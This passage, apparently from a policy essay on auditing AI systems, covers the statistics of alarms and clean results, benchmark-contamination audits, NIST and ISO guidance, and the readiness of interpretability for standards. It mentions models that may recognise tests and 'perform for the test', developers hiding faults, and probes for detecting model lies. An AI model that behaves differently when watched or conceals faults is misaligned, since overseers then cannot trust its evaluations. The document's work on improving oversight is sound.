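In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by $s/f$, or 16. The strength of an alarm depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which an examiner can estimate from systems known to be sound. The strength of a clean result depends mostly on the miss rate, which is harder to measure. A developer usually wants a clean result and can increase the miss rate by hiding the fault. Unlike a clean result, an alarm also usually gives an investigator something to check.

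A test strict enough to support an accusation can miss so many real problems that passing it does not clear a system. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether language models do better on the published form of benchmark questions, which could mean the models have seen those questions before. The audit's strict rule raised false alarms in at most 0.4% of simulated audits. But with 200 questions, it detected a planted ten-point advantage only 5% of the time on one benchmark and 11% on another. A less strict rule detected the same advantage 96% and 100% of the time. *CleanScore* warns auditors who have only tens of questions not to treat a wide interval as reassurance.

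One argument against a low standard for alarms is that many alarms could be false. In the worked example, 45 of the 125 alarms were false, and if only 1% of systems had the fault, about 86% would be. Another is that a competitor or campaigner could run many analyses and publish the most alarming one, just as a bank could publish the most reassuring.

A sensible rule would match the strength of the evidence required to the action that follows. A weak alarm can justify another test, but a fine or a ban needs strong evidence. A clean result that allows a developer to deploy a system should also meet a higher standard than an alarm that only leads to more testing.

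### What NIST and ISO offer

Existing guidance partly covers these requirements. Mukundan and colleagues point to MEASURE 2.5 in NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which calls for demonstrating that a system is valid and reliable before deployment. The accompanying playbook recommends documenting assumptions and responding when people use a system outside the conditions its developer validated.

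In AI 800-3, NIST advises evaluators to define what they are measuring and disclose their assumptions, but it covers benchmark scores, not explanations. A related draft, AI 800-2, also covers benchmarks, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes it as voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests. In August, NIST (2026) also announced TEVV-Athlon, a customisable framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems.

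The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed explanations more directly in TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It describes explanation methods and the purposes they can serve. The March draft from ISO/IEC (2025) has sections on evaluating explanations, confirmation bias and excessive persuasion, but none devoted to confidence intervals, stability or error rates.

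The draft's definition of an explanation is also too broad for oversight. An explanation can give either a "rationale", the information behind a decision, or a "justification", information that would be sufficient to choose that decision. A justification doesn't have to include the factors that affected the system, so a bank could meet the definition by citing a good reason to refuse a loan even if that reason played no part in the refusal.

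### Whether the science is ready for standards

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want researchers to develop shared guidelines for checking claims about model internals. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. They cite precedents such as MIAME, which sets out the minimum information biologists should report about certain genetic experiments.

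Their guidelines would be "guides, not doctrines", partly because a study that passes a checklist can seem more rigorous than it is. They also write that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. This is a reason not to make a number such as 0.8 a legal threshold now.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more sceptical about auditing the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that the science is too young and developers' claims too vague for anyone to verify them cleanly. Cotra thinks outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions and for people to judge the investigators. METR's report explained its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

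This is a good objection to pass marks for claims about hidden motives, because nobody knows whether the planted faults resemble real ones. It is weaker against reporting requirements, since making developers define their claims, list their specifications and publish failed runs would produce much of the evidence Cotra wants. It is also weaker for lending models, where examiners can cheaply build models that discriminate by postcode and test whether a method detects the discrimination.

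Power calculations would improve audits even without a pass mark. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes that researchers who evaluate language models rarely plan their sample sizes and usually accept whatever size the dataset has. In its own audits, which compare suspect questions with a clean set of 250, some weak effects would remain undetectable at the intended power however many suspect questions the auditor added. An auditor who has only a few systems known to be sound for comparison could face the same limit. A power calculation depends on the size and kind of fault the auditor assumes, so it can't guarantee that the audit will find a different one.

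Measuring an explanation's usefulness also requires statistics, although people who take the pragmatic view may consider much of this unnecessary if the explanation helps someone do a task. *Pando* (2026) tests interpretability methods on models that won't explain themselves. It scores an agent's attempt to work out a model's decision rule and records when the agent names an irrelevant input. Its intervals treat each model as one observation, which avoids counting many queries to one model as independent evidence. If the task is to find hidden faults, a test of usefulness is a seeded test. For oversight, the test should also include developers who try to make the method fail.

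Others would rely on behavioural tests instead of explanations. This is probably right for the bank's claim about postcode, since an auditor can change the postcode and measure the effect. Behavioural tests are less convincing for systems that may recognise when they are being tested. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) criticises oversight based on benchmarks because benchmarks don't capture how models "perform for the test".

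Internal evidence justifies the effort of collecting it only if it adds to what behavioural tests can find. In the lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues, probes that read only a model's replies scored 0.78 for one model and 0.91 for another. Full internal access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08 respectively, but it made detection worse for some new kinds of lie. A developer who wants credit for an explanation method could report how many planted faults the method found that behavioural tests with the same budget missed.
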